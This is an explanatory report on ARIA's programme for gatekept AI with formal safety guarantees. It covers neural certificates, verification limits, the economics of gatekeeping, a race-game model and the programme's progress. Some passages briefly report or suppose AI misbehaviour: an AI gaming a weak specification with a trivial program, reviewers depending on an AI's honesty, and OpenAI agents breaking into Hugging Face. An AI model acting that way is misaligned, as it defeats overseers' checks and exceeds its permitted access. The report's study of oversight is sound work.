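The value falls by one at every step until the buffer is full, and it never goes below 1. So the buffer must fill within 13 steps, wherever in the cycle it starts. Once it is full, the value may jump back to 14, because the required event has happened and a new countdown begins.

Suppose the network had proposed the number of free places instead. This falls from 7 to 0 as the buffer fills, but it rises from 1 to 2 when the buffer goes from six packets to five. The checker would return that step as a counterexample.

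The checker combines the circuit and the network into a logical formula that can be true only if some step breaks the rule. A program called a solver then looks for values that make the formula true, without going through the states one by one. If it establishes that no such values exist, the proof is complete.

Giacobbe and colleagues tried this on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a five-hour limit per task. Their networks had only 13 hidden neurons. The method proved 180 tasks. The best commercial tool they tested proved 156, and two leading academic tools proved 117 and 57. Each proof covers every possible run of the design, however long it lasts. The method failed on all ten versions of one design because training got stuck, while the commercial tool proved all ten.

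In these tests, checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks, and at least ten times longer in 46%, even though people often justify certificates by saying they are much easier to check than to find. Having a certificate still made the problem much easier. But the solver had to search for a reason why no bad step exists, whereas a program that checks a fully written proof only has to follow it. An AI could help further by also writing out that reasoning.

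### Certificates for probabilities

If chance affects the outcome, the certificate has to bound a probability. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a controller together with a function $V$ that is never negative. $V$ must be at most 1 where the system starts and at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, and it must fall on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. The chance that $V$ ever reaches $\lambda$ is then at most $1/\lambda$, by the same inequality that Bengio and colleagues used for their posterior. With $\lambda = 100$, the system reaches its goal safely at least 99% of the time.

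Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound,

$$P(\text{reaches the goal safely}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and at each step $V$ falls on average to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. The system needs at least $N$ steps to reach an unsafe state. In one example, this raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87%.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that had to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every move. The state was two numbers, the agent's position. They could not prove anything about a single controller trained for the whole route, so they divided the route into legs and allowed up to four hours for each. The final route had three legs, with guaranteed success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route.

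None of the plotted paths for this route hit a wall, so the true probability was probably much higher than the proven 33%. But a gatekeeper can rely only on the proven figure, which is far too low for a power grid.

### From two generators to 13,659 nodes

A power grid has thousands of variables. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten slices, it has 100 boxes to check for two variables and 10,000 for four. A standard medium-sized test grid has 118 nodes, and one variable per node would give $10^{118}$ boxes.

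Verification can be slow even for small systems. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a Lyapunov function trained for a power system with two generators and four variables. One verifier had not confirmed the function after seven days, though a more efficient one provided the guarantee. For railway power supplies, *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) replaces the exact solver with a check on a finite mesh of points. If the function can change by at most a known amount between neighbouring points, a large enough margin at each point guarantees that the condition also holds between them. However, each extra variable still multiplies the number of points needed.

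A proof may also cover very little. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) measured the share of the state space in a region that a ring-shaped network would never leave once inside. With a standard linear controller, the share was 60% for two variables, 4.3% for six and 0.55% for eight. With eight variables, a gatekeeper that relied on this region would have to refuse operation in more than 99% of the state space.

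*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reports by far the largest results. It avoids the explosion by considering only monotone systems, where raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In its traffic model, for example, more cars on one stretch of motorway never lead to fewer cars on another a moment later. The worst case in any box is therefore its top corner, so one simulation can cover the whole box. If all the variables lie between 0 and 10, the highest values at the next step come from starting with every variable at 10.

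| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators linked like a 118-node grid | 118 | 125 | 9.7 seconds |
| Oscillators linked like a 2,383-node grid | 2,383 | 2,390 | 30 seconds |
| Oscillators linked like a 13,659-node grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Protein production in a cell | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

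The two older methods that Alavi and colleagues used for comparison had already failed on a population model with three variables, after 12 hours.

In the grid-like cases, the method produced a controller and a proof that it keeps every oscillator's phase below 22.5 degrees forever, if all of them start below 11.25 degrees. These systems are large for a formal guarantee, but much simpler than real grids. Each node has a single variable, and the controller can adjust every node directly. The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. On a real grid, a frequency or voltage that is too low can be as dangerous as one that is too high.

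Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which might extend the method to real grids. They tested only systems that are already monotone, so their results show that the method can handle thousands of variables when a system has this structure, but not that a typical grid has it.

### Proving the parts separately

Another way to avoid the explosion is to prove something about each part and combine the proofs. ARIA funded theoretical work on this by Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part assumes something about its inputs and guarantees something about its outputs. In the simplest case, engineers have to show that

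$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

The first condition means that if the part's state $s$ is safe ($\varphi$) and its input $i$ meets the assumption ($\alpha$), its next state $u(s,i)$ is safe too. The second means that if the state is safe, the output $v(s)$ meets the guarantee ($\gamma$). The whole system is safe if the parts' guarantees and the engineers' assumptions about the outside world together imply every part's assumptions.

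For example, suppose two neighbouring areas of a grid have frequency deviations $d_1$ and $d_2$, and each second

$$d_1' = \tfrac12 d_1 + \tfrac14 d_2 + w_1, \qquad d_2' = \tfrac12 d_2 + \tfrac14 d_1 + w_2,$$

where the disturbances $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at most 0.05 Hz in size. Each area assumes that its neighbour is within 0.2 Hz and promises to stay within 0.2 Hz itself. It can keep this promise, because $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2$. The argument may look circular, but each promise about the next second depends only on where the neighbour is now, so ordinary induction works. A thousand areas would need a thousand small proofs instead of one enormous one.

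However, some safe systems have no such proof. Suppose the first area's deviation changes by $+\tfrac12 d_2$ instead of $+\tfrac14 d_2$, and the second area's by $-\tfrac12 d_1$. If each area may assume only that its neighbour stays within some limit $b$, it has to show that $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 b + 0.05 \le b$, which is false for every $b$. Giving the areas different limits doesn't help. The system is still safe, because the combined deviation $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$ shrinks by 29% each second before the disturbances are added, so if it starts within 0.25 Hz it stays there. To prove this, a verifier has to consider both areas together.

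Capucci and Myers extend their rule to Lyapunov functions for continuous systems. They also give conditions under which a proof about a simplified model carries over to the detailed one. They leave practical implementation to future work, so their paper has no results on size or speed.

*Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) reports tests of a verification method on modified standard grids with 9, 39 and 118 nodes. The method checks a condition on each device, then checks the connections with an algorithm that spreads the work across the network. It guarantees that the grid is stable, which is only part of what a safety specification would require. The algorithm's running time still depends on the size of the network and on how engineers tune the algorithm.

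### Doing the slow part in advance

A barrier certificate can also help with the second limit, because engineers can find and check it before the system runs. If it comes with a controller that keeps the system below the barrier, that controller can serve as the backup, and the states below the barrier are recoverable. In the simplest design, the gatekeeper only has to predict the next state and evaluate the certificate there. If the certificate is a small neural network, evaluating it takes at most a few thousand multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in microseconds. The lookup in classical Simplex is fast for the same reason.

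The saving lasts only as long as the model stays the same. If a storm brings down a line, the equations change and the old certificate may no longer hold. At the speeds Alavi and colleagues report, a new certificate for the network with 2,383 nodes would take half a minute, which fits between two dispatch decisions. One for 13,659 nodes would take 13 minutes, so a backup would have to run the grid for two or three decisions. Engineers could prepare certificates for the larger network in advance. On one machine, covering the loss of each of 1,000 lines would take about nine days, and covering the loss of every pair of those lines would take more than twelve years.

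### Verified software

Software has the longest record of large proofs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes two landmarks. One is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). Its designers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of bugs that attackers exploit. The other is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code with a proof that the two are equivalent.

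HACMS was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its teams put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles and had experts attack them. According to ARIA's updated thesis, the components held up under sustained attack, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can improve security outside the laboratory, but it concerns particular components and does not prove that the whole helicopter was safe.

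Fisher and colleagues credit the progress to faster processors, more automation, better infrastructure, specialised logics, and a decision to develop the code and the proof together instead of trying to verify finished programs. An engineer who can't prove something about a piece of code can then rewrite the code. Similarly, in ARIA's original workflow, a controller network that is too hard to verify is retrained or simplified.

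The main obstacle to verification has been labour. The updated thesis notes that the effort of proving software correct has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

### Can AI write the proofs?

There are good reasons to expect that verification can be fast and broad enough. The updated thesis cites work, published in *Nature* by November 2025, on an AI system that formally proves mathematical statements at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also cites DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to break a proof into smaller goals. Formal proof suits this kind of training because a checker can mark every attempt automatically, without people judging the answers.

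However, solving a competition problem is easier in some ways than verifying software. The problem's statement takes a few lines, and the organisers know that it has a solution. A claim about a large program may be false because the program has a bug, and even a true claim may depend on thousands of smaller facts about the code. An AI that writes both the program and the proof can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a design that is easy to prove correct.

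Meanwhile, AI is producing much more code that needs checking. According to the updated thesis, AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. In its more modest example, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Existing proof software could also slow AI down, because its designers built it for people. ARIA wants a system that lets many agents work on the same proof in parallel and add facts without rechecking everything. That would help a gatekeeper whose model changes often, because when a line fails, the verifier could repeat only the parts of the proof that depend on it.

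### Cheaper proofs, more to review

Suppose that proving a component correct takes nine weeks, and that writing and reviewing its specification takes one. If AI cuts the proof time to zero, the total falls from ten weeks to one. Further progress in proof search can't reduce it any more, because only the specification work remains. The updated thesis similarly predicts that trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

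The amount of review can also grow. If AI agents produce 1,000 verified components a week, each with a two-page specification, and a careful reviewer reads ten pages an hour, the reading alone takes 200 hours, which is full-time work for five people. They would also have to check that the specifications fit together and that each proof is about the version of the program the company runs, not an earlier one.

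Mistakes in a specification matter more when an AI searches for whatever is easiest to prove. For example, someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A human programmer would still write one that sorts the list, because the customer obviously wants that. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, and its proof is much shorter.

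ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, which should catch mistakes like this one. Reviewers could also reuse specifications that others have examined. But if the same AI drafts the specification and chooses which examples to show, reviewers depend partly on its honesty. This may be why the updated thesis says the benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, even though a checker tests every proof.

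### What better proof search can't fix

An AI that could instantly find the shortest proof of any true statement would remove most of the labour that has kept verified software small. It would also find many certificates that current training methods miss, and it could replace a solver's long search with a proof that a simple program can check.

Some true statements would still have no proof short enough to use. Giacobbe and colleagues note that checking hardware designs belongs to a class of problems called PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that some true answers to these problems have no short proof of any kind.

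Size can be a hard limit on verification. A controller might store a separate, arbitrary command for every combination of working and broken lines. Any of these entries could be dangerous, so a checker has to read them all. At a million entries a second, that takes 13 days for the 1.1 trillion combinations of 40 lines and about 37,000 years for 60 lines. Unless the entries follow a pattern that a proof can use, the only remedy is a different controller.

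Verification also has to meet the system's deadlines, which better proof search can't extend. If a device needs a new command every millisecond, reading the sensors and checking the command must both fit into that millisecond. Preparing a certificate in advance avoids this limit, but only in situations the certificate covers.

Many broad tasks are not urgent. A change to a payroll program can wait a week while an AI looks for a proof. Many urgent tasks, such as braking a car, need only a small world model. Cyber defence is harder because it can be both broad and urgent. An intruder may use a flaw that nobody has modelled, and the defending AI may have minutes to write a repair and prove that it won't break anything else. Until the proof is ready, a gatekeeper can allow only responses that engineers verified beforehand.

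## Could a gatekept AI compete with an unrestricted one?

A company that has to wait for a proof before it can repair its network is at a disadvantage if a rival's AI can act at once. Every gatekeeper has disadvantages of this kind. In the later revision of his thesis, Dalrymple writes that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. A grid operator would judge a substitute by its costs and accidents. A developer would also have to consider what rival developers will do.

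### Where a gatekept system loses value

A gatekept system can lose value in five ways:

- The gatekeeper refuses actions that would have been safe, because its model is cautious or the verifier found no proof in time.
- After a refusal, a fallback does the job less well.
- Checking takes time, so commands rely on older readings or come too late.
- People have to build, review and update the world model and the specification.
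- Some tasks can't go through a gatekeeper at all, because nobody can specify them well enough.

Suppose an unrestricted AI dispatcher would save a grid operator £300 million a year compared with the conventional program. (All numbers here are invented.) With a gatekeeper, 4% of the AI's commands fail the check, and each time the conventional program makes three decisions before the AI gets control back. If these periods don't overlap, the conventional program is in charge 12% of the time, which costs £36 million a year. If checking delays cost another £4 million and the modelling team costs £10 million, the operator still saves £250 million a year, or 83% of the original figure. The loss could be larger, because failed checks are probably most common when the grid is under strain, which may be when the AI would save the most.

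The performance loss from gatekeeping can be small on narrow tasks. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, agents with adaptive shields earned between 84% and 108% of the reward that unshielded agents earned.

The tasks left out are probably a much bigger loss. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, recorded around the end of 2024, Dalrymple said his approach would not produce "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI that can take over an office job as it stands. He thought people could not, or would not bother to, define most economically valuable work in enough detail. He also expected the biggest disadvantage for developers to be the need for a different business model. A company can sell one chatbot to everyone, whereas each gatekept system needs its own model, specification and tools for the people who review them.

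### What could make up for the losses

The most direct gain is fewer accidents. Suppose the unrestricted dispatcher has a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs £6 billion, and the gatekeeper cuts this chance to 0.01%. The expected cost falls from £60 million a year to £0.6 million. After subtracting this cost, the unrestricted system is worth £240 million a year and the gatekept one about £249 million.

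But this assumes that the operator pays for the whole blackout. If households and businesses bear two thirds of the cost, the unrestricted system is worth £280 million to the operator and the gatekept one about £250 million. The operator would choose the unrestricted system, although society would do better with the gatekeeper. Competition alone won't fix this, so someone would have to make the operator liable for the damage or require the check by law.

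A gatekeeper may also make it possible to use AI where nobody would accept an unrestricted system. Dalrymple's example on the podcast is the manufacture of monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that treat many diseases. Biologists with PhDs supervise the vats where manufacturers grow them, and he expected that safe automation could cut the cost by orders of magnitude. Here the gatekept AI competes with expensive human supervision. It avoids competing with an unrestricted system only while regulators and customers refuse to accept one, and a few years of good results might change their minds.

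Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers could spread the cost of verification over many systems. They assume that developers must pay for thorough testing again with every new AI, while a good specification and verification method can be reused at a much lower cost. For example, if the first specification and model cost £20 million, each later check costs £0.5 million, and testing costs £3 million per system, verification is cheaper overall from the ninth system. Verification would save less if the world model needed constant updating. Testing may also become cheaper, because developers can reuse much of their test software.

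Finally, verifiers could make AI more capable. Dalrymple argued on the podcast that formal models could give AI the same automatic feedback in electrical or mechanical engineering that it already gets in mathematics and coding. He conceded that a developer could use this feedback to train an AI and then leave out the safety measures. So the feedback might make gatekept systems more capable without giving them a lasting advantage over unrestricted ones.

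### Would anyone choose it?

Sceptics expect the economy to adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems exist. They have a good case in general office work, where a buyer who wants help with contracts, spreadsheets and emails would have to give up most of that help or wait for someone to write specifications for the tasks. The benefits of greater safety would also go largely to other people.

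ARIA's planned demonstrations would have answered only part of this objection. Dalrymple looked for well-understood, predictable applications where unreliability was holding AI back, and these are also where a gatekept AI has the best chance of competing. A gatekept AI could also beat existing operations, as the programme intended, and still perform far worse than an unrestricted one.

Dalrymple replies that a gatekept system doesn't have to replace chatbots. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he pointed out that leading developers had promised safety measures for very dangerous capabilities but didn't know what those measures would be, so in effect they were promising to stop. A developer would earn more by using a dangerous AI only to solve formally specified problems than by not using it at all. This argument is strong if the developer would otherwise stop, but if it would instead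 release the AI with weaker safeguards, the gatekept system would again have to compete with an unrestricted one.

### A race between two developers

A developer may be willing to pay for safety but afraid that a rival won't. *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a supporter's summary of the thesis, describes changing the incentives in this race as a key motivation for the programme. In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple models the race as a game between two players. Each chooses either a safe design, in which superhuman AI works only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, or mainstream AI. The rules are:

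- One player wins the race. If both choose the same design, each has a 50% chance. A lone safe player has a 5% chance.
- The winner's design determines the risk of an accident, which is 0.6% for a safe design and 50% for a mainstream one. An accident leaves both players with nothing.
- If mainstream AI wins without an accident, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.10.
- If a safe design wins without an accident, the winner gets about 0.66 and the loser gets 99% of that, because Dalrymple assumes that the winner would share the benefits.

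The winner with a safe design gets less because of a delay. For $T$ years, safe designs earn only a fraction $\alpha_0$ of what mainstream AI would earn. During that time, the players use them to build defences against rogue AI, after which they can safely use unrestricted AI and earn the full amount. The share of the total value that remains is

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T,$$

where $\gamma$ is the value today of £1 a year from now. Dalrymple used the main US interest rate at the time, 5.33%, so $\gamma$ is about 0.95. With a delay of ten years, $\gamma^T$ is 0.595, which means that 59.5% of the total value comes after the delay and 40.5% during it. He set $\alpha_0$ at 16.9%, so

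$$\alpha = 0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66.$$

Each player's average payoff follows from the rules:

- Both safe: $0.994 \times (0.663 + 0.657)/2 \approx 0.66$
- Lone safe player: $0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.663 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 \approx 0.08$
- Lone mainstream player: $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.657 \approx 0.51$
- Neither safe: $0.5 \times (1 + 0.10)/2 \approx 0.28$

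| A player's own choice | Payoff if the rival chooses safe | Payoff if the rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe designs, a player who switches alone sees their payoff fall from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream AI, it falls from 0.28 to 0.08. Neither player gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Two players who don't trust each other can get stuck with mainstream AI, even though each would get more than twice as much if both chose safe designs.

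A more competitive safe design would remove the problem. If a lone safe player had a 37% chance of winning instead of 5%, choosing the safe design would be better whatever the rival did.

### How dangerous does mainstream AI have to be?

Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the least confident answer to a question with two possible outcomes, since it can't be off by more than 50 percentage points. The figure isn't an estimate from evidence.

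If the risk is $p$, a lone mainstream player gets about $0.95(1-p) + 0.033$. This is more than the 0.656 from mutual safety when $p$ is below about 34%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual safety. Above about 93%, choosing safe is always better. These are the payoffs at three levels of risk:

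| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Lone mainstream player | Lone safe player | Neither safe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.44 | Neither safe |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Both safe, or neither |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Both safe |

At a risk of 20%, mutual safety would be stable only if using a gatekept system caused a much shorter delay, of at most five years. At a risk of 10%, the delay could last only about two years.

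*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how both players may prefer racing to mutual restraint when the risk is very low, which leaves them no reason to cooperate. This doesn't happen with Dalrymple's numbers, because the payoff for losing a mainstream race is so low. Even with no accident risk, racing gives each player an average payoff of only 0.55.

The other assumptions can change more before mutual safety stops being stable. Here each one changes while the rest stay the same:

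| Assumption | Value in the thesis | Mutual safety is unstable if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk of mainstream AI | 50% | below 34% |
| Accident risk of safe designs | 0.6% | above 24% |
| Delay | 10 years | above 17 years |
| Share of mainstream returns during the delay | 16.9% | no value, even zero |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% | above 9.5% |
| Loser's share when both are safe | 99% of the winner's | below 49% |

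The accident risk of mainstream AI matters most. It has the least room to change in proportion to its size. People also disagree about it most, and they can't measure it in advance. Each player acts on its own estimate, so one player with a low estimate is enough to start a race.

The discount rate matters a lot too. Another chart by Dalrymple uses a rate of 1%, which gives much more weight to the distant future, and shows that mutual safety is then stable when the accident risk is above about 9%. But companies often demand returns of more than 9.5% a year on risky investments, and with discount rates that high they would prefer to defect.

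Sharing the benefits is nearly as important. If the loser gets only 10% of the winner's value even when both are safe, as in a mainstream race, mutual safety is worth 0.36 to each player on average, and defecting from it is worth 0.48. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma even at a 50% accident risk. So safe technology would not be enough without a believable promise to share the benefits.

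### Fifteen years and 5%

For cooperation to be stable, Dalrymple's thesis requires safe designs to end the period of greatest danger in under 15 years and to earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. These limits are approximate, since at exactly 15 years and 5%, mutual safety is worth 0.48 and defecting is worth 0.50. If safe designs earn 5%, the period can last about 14 years, and if it lasts 15 years, they must earn nearly 9%.

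The programme was also meant to change what the players believed. Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years of research and 3% returns. On those numbers, mutual safety is worth only 0.23, less than the 0.28 from racing, so neither player would want an agreement. He hoped that a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%. Mutual safety would then be worth 0.53, only slightly more than the 0.50 from defecting, and this advantage disappears if a player thinks the accident risk of mainstream AI is below 47%.

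Since then, AI has advanced faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

Faster AI progress could shorten the delay for safe designs by speeding up the writing of models and proofs, but it also leaves less time to prepare them. On the podcast, Dalrymple guessed that if developers kept scaling AI up as usual, six or seven years would pass between AI too dangerous to release normally and AI too powerful to contain. The delay in his game is ten years, so waiting for a safe design works only if the players agree to slow down. He expected ARIA's demonstration in about 2028. If the dangerous period starts before the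 tools are ready, the players will have no safe design to choose, even if the payoffs favour one.

The condition on returns is also demanding. Suppose unconstrained AI would add 10% a year to the growth of a £3 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's. The extra output in the first year would be £300 billion, 5% of which is £15 billion. The target in the updated thesis is applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If each is worth £500 million, reaching 5% would take 30 of them in the first year and 63 in the second, because growth compounds. But this condition matters much less than the delay. If safe designs need only ten years, mutual safety is stable in Dalrymple's model even if they earn nothing during that time.

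### Why rivals would have to trust each other

Even when mutual safety is stable, a player should choose safety only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. With the thesis's payoffs, the player must be at least 57% confident that the rival will. This threshold rises to 82% if mainstream AI has a 40% accident risk, and falls to 23% if the risk is 70%.

More players make this harder. If a developer has four rivals and a single defector can ruin the agreement, it needs to be about 87% confident that each rival will comply to be 57% confident that all four will, assuming they decide independently. This is only a rough guide, since the payoffs would also change.

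On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple said that the players also need common knowledge of the danger. A developer that takes the danger seriously may still race if it thinks that its rival doesn't, or that its rival doubts the developer's own concern. He believed that the heads of the leading laboratories had this common knowledge, but that many other decision-makers in laboratories and governments did not. He hoped that a safe demonstration of dangerous behaviour in a contained AI would convince them.

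Proof certificates could provide some of the missing trust. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the inspections that helped countries agree on nuclear treaties, because a rival can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. But a certificate shows only that one system meets its specification, and that system's owner could still be running an unrestricted one elsewhere.

Dalrymple proposed a separate measure for this on the podcast, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Every advanced AI chip would come with a secure processor that checks each large computation against agreed rules and blocks any that break them. A group of stakeholders could vote to update the rules. If anyone opened the case, sensors would trigger tiny fuses that make the chip useless. Outsiders would not need to see what the chip was computing, but inspectors would need access to every factory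 that makes such chips. Dalrymple thought that about 20 highly skilled engineers could develop this in 12 to 18 months. It would help only once most of the computing power available for training advanced AI came from chips with the new hardware, and developers already own many chips without it.

Developers' conduct in 2026 suggests that they will accept delays of weeks for safety, but not of ten years. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call on the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Yet in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing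 development* (2026), Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A player in a stag hunt behaves this way when it doesn't trust the others. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does little to create such trust. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it doesn't stop a company that expects its rivals to defect from defecting first.

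## What has ARIA's programme shown, and why did it change course?

ARIA's programme was meant to show developers and governments that a gatekept AI could do useful work in the real world. It has funded a lot of mathematical research, some modelling tools and a detailed study of drug supply chains. But ARIA cancelled the stage in which teams were to put a gatekeeper in charge of a real system, and most of the new money is going to verified software.

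### The plan of 2024

When ARIA launched the programme, it said very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI because people considered them impossible or impractical. It promised to build a gatekeeper and demonstrate it in one domain by the end of the programme (The Next Web, *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’*, 2024). The programme's £59 million budget was about 7% of the £800 million ARIA had received for its first five years.

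The work had three technical areas:

| Area | Task |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs |
| Machine learning | Use frontier AI to help experts write the models, and to train controllers |
| Applications | Put a gatekept AI in charge of a critical physical system and beat existing operations |

The applications depended on the other two areas. For example, a team working on the grid would need the language to describe the grid, and then a controller that came with a proof.

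ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. It first planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to its funding page. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the funding call, *ARIA*, gives a budget of £14.2 million for three to six teams to work on the proof software and the tools people would use with it. Their projects would last 27 to 30 months, and ARIA would decide after 12 months whether to continue.

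### Twenty-two theory projects and one language

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, most at universities. Together they are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems will use to write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

Existing modelling languages each handle some kinds of behaviour well, but they mostly don't let a proof combine them. For example, the temperature in a refrigerated lorry carrying vaccines changes continuously, which calls for differential equations. The vaccines also pass through a series of stages (packed, loaded, cleared by customs), and a delay at customs is partly a matter of chance. A proof that the vaccines arrive cold has to account for all of this.

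Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, compares the most ambitious version in ARIA's updated thesis to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea behind most business databases. The main users of that version would be AI agents.

The projects approach this in very different ways. Mirco Giacobbe's team in Birmingham works on certificates for systems with random behaviour, Vanessa Kosoy's project is about learning theory, and several others use category theory, a branch of mathematics well suited to describing how parts combine. One result is Capucci and Myers's theorem on proving properties of a system's parts separately. In May 2026 Ammann still described the common language as a goal of the programme.

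### Tools for writing models

HASH, a British start-up, leads the work on how people and AI agents write and review models together. HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, describes several existing tools on the company's page about the programme. One is Petrinaut, a browser-based tool for drawing and simulating Petri nets. A Petri net shows a process as a set of places that hold tokens. For example, if each token is a batch of medicine, passing a quality test moves it from "waiting" to "released".

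Simulating such a net shows what can happen in the runs someone tries, but it doesn't prove that an untested batch can never reach "released". Vilkinsons writes that HASH hopes to extend its platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety, so the platform did not yet provide them in May 2026.

ARIA also wants a database that checks proofs when it saves data. If an agent added a second route to "released" in the model of the medicine factory, the database could reject the change unless it came with a proof that every route still includes a test. If two agents made conflicting changes, the database would report which rule the changes broke together, whereas ordinary version-control software reports which lines of text differ. This would be useful for a gatekeeper whose model changes every week, but it is still a design goal.

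### Drug supply chains

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams had joined the applications area, two of them led by Oxford. ARIA's call suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible subjects. In this first phase, the teams prepared for deployment and did not have to put a gatekeeper into service. ARIA's programme page gives most space to SAILS, a supply-chain project led by HASH.

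The SAILS team describes its 2025 work in ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. The team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 biopharmaceutical supply-chain managers at more than 40 companies. With researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, it built a library of supply-chain processes and turned them into mathematical models. It also generated artificial data because companies are reluctant to share their own.

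One use it proposes is keeping medicines cold in transit. Many must stay between 2 and 8°C. At present, a monitor travels with the shipment, and if it records a temperature outside the range, staff assess whether the product is still usable. An AI could instead predict the problem from the weather, the route and the readings so far, and reroute the shipment or pause it until the temperature settles. The world model would include the available routes, how quickly the product degrades, and whether a replacement exists.

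The team's safety rules for this system include:

- never recommend an action that increases the risk of leaving the temperature range;
- never deliver a product that has failed an assessment or still needs one;
- always detect and respond to such events correctly;
- when redirecting products, make sure that overall business and patient needs are met.

These are sensible instructions for a person, but a verifier couldn't use them yet. Suppose a patient needs a medicine today, and the faster route has a 2% risk of overheating it, compared with 1% on the slower route. The first rule forbids the faster route, but the last may require it. The third rule also needs a probability, because no controller can guarantee that it will always detect overheating if sensors sometimes fail.

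Another example shows how much depends on the people who review specifications. For a system that plans factory capacity, the second requirement on the team's list is that "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". The team obviously meant the opposite, and a human planner would realise this at once, but a controller proven to meet the rule as written would waste money.

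### Why the companies weren't ready

The interviews are probably the most useful result so far, because they show the obstacles an ordinary company would face in using a gatekeeper. Much of the knowledge a world model needs is in people's heads, such as how they weigh one risk against another and when they will bend a rule. Data is spread across separate systems, some factory machines store it only locally, and suppliers may refuse to share theirs.

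Attitudes to AI varied widely, but many interviewees didn't want full automation soon. They wanted to check, approve and edit what an AI proposed. When they couldn't see how it had reached a recommendation, some repeated the whole analysis by hand, so the AI added to their work even when it rarely made mistakes. A certificate could save them that effort, but only if they trusted the model it was based on.

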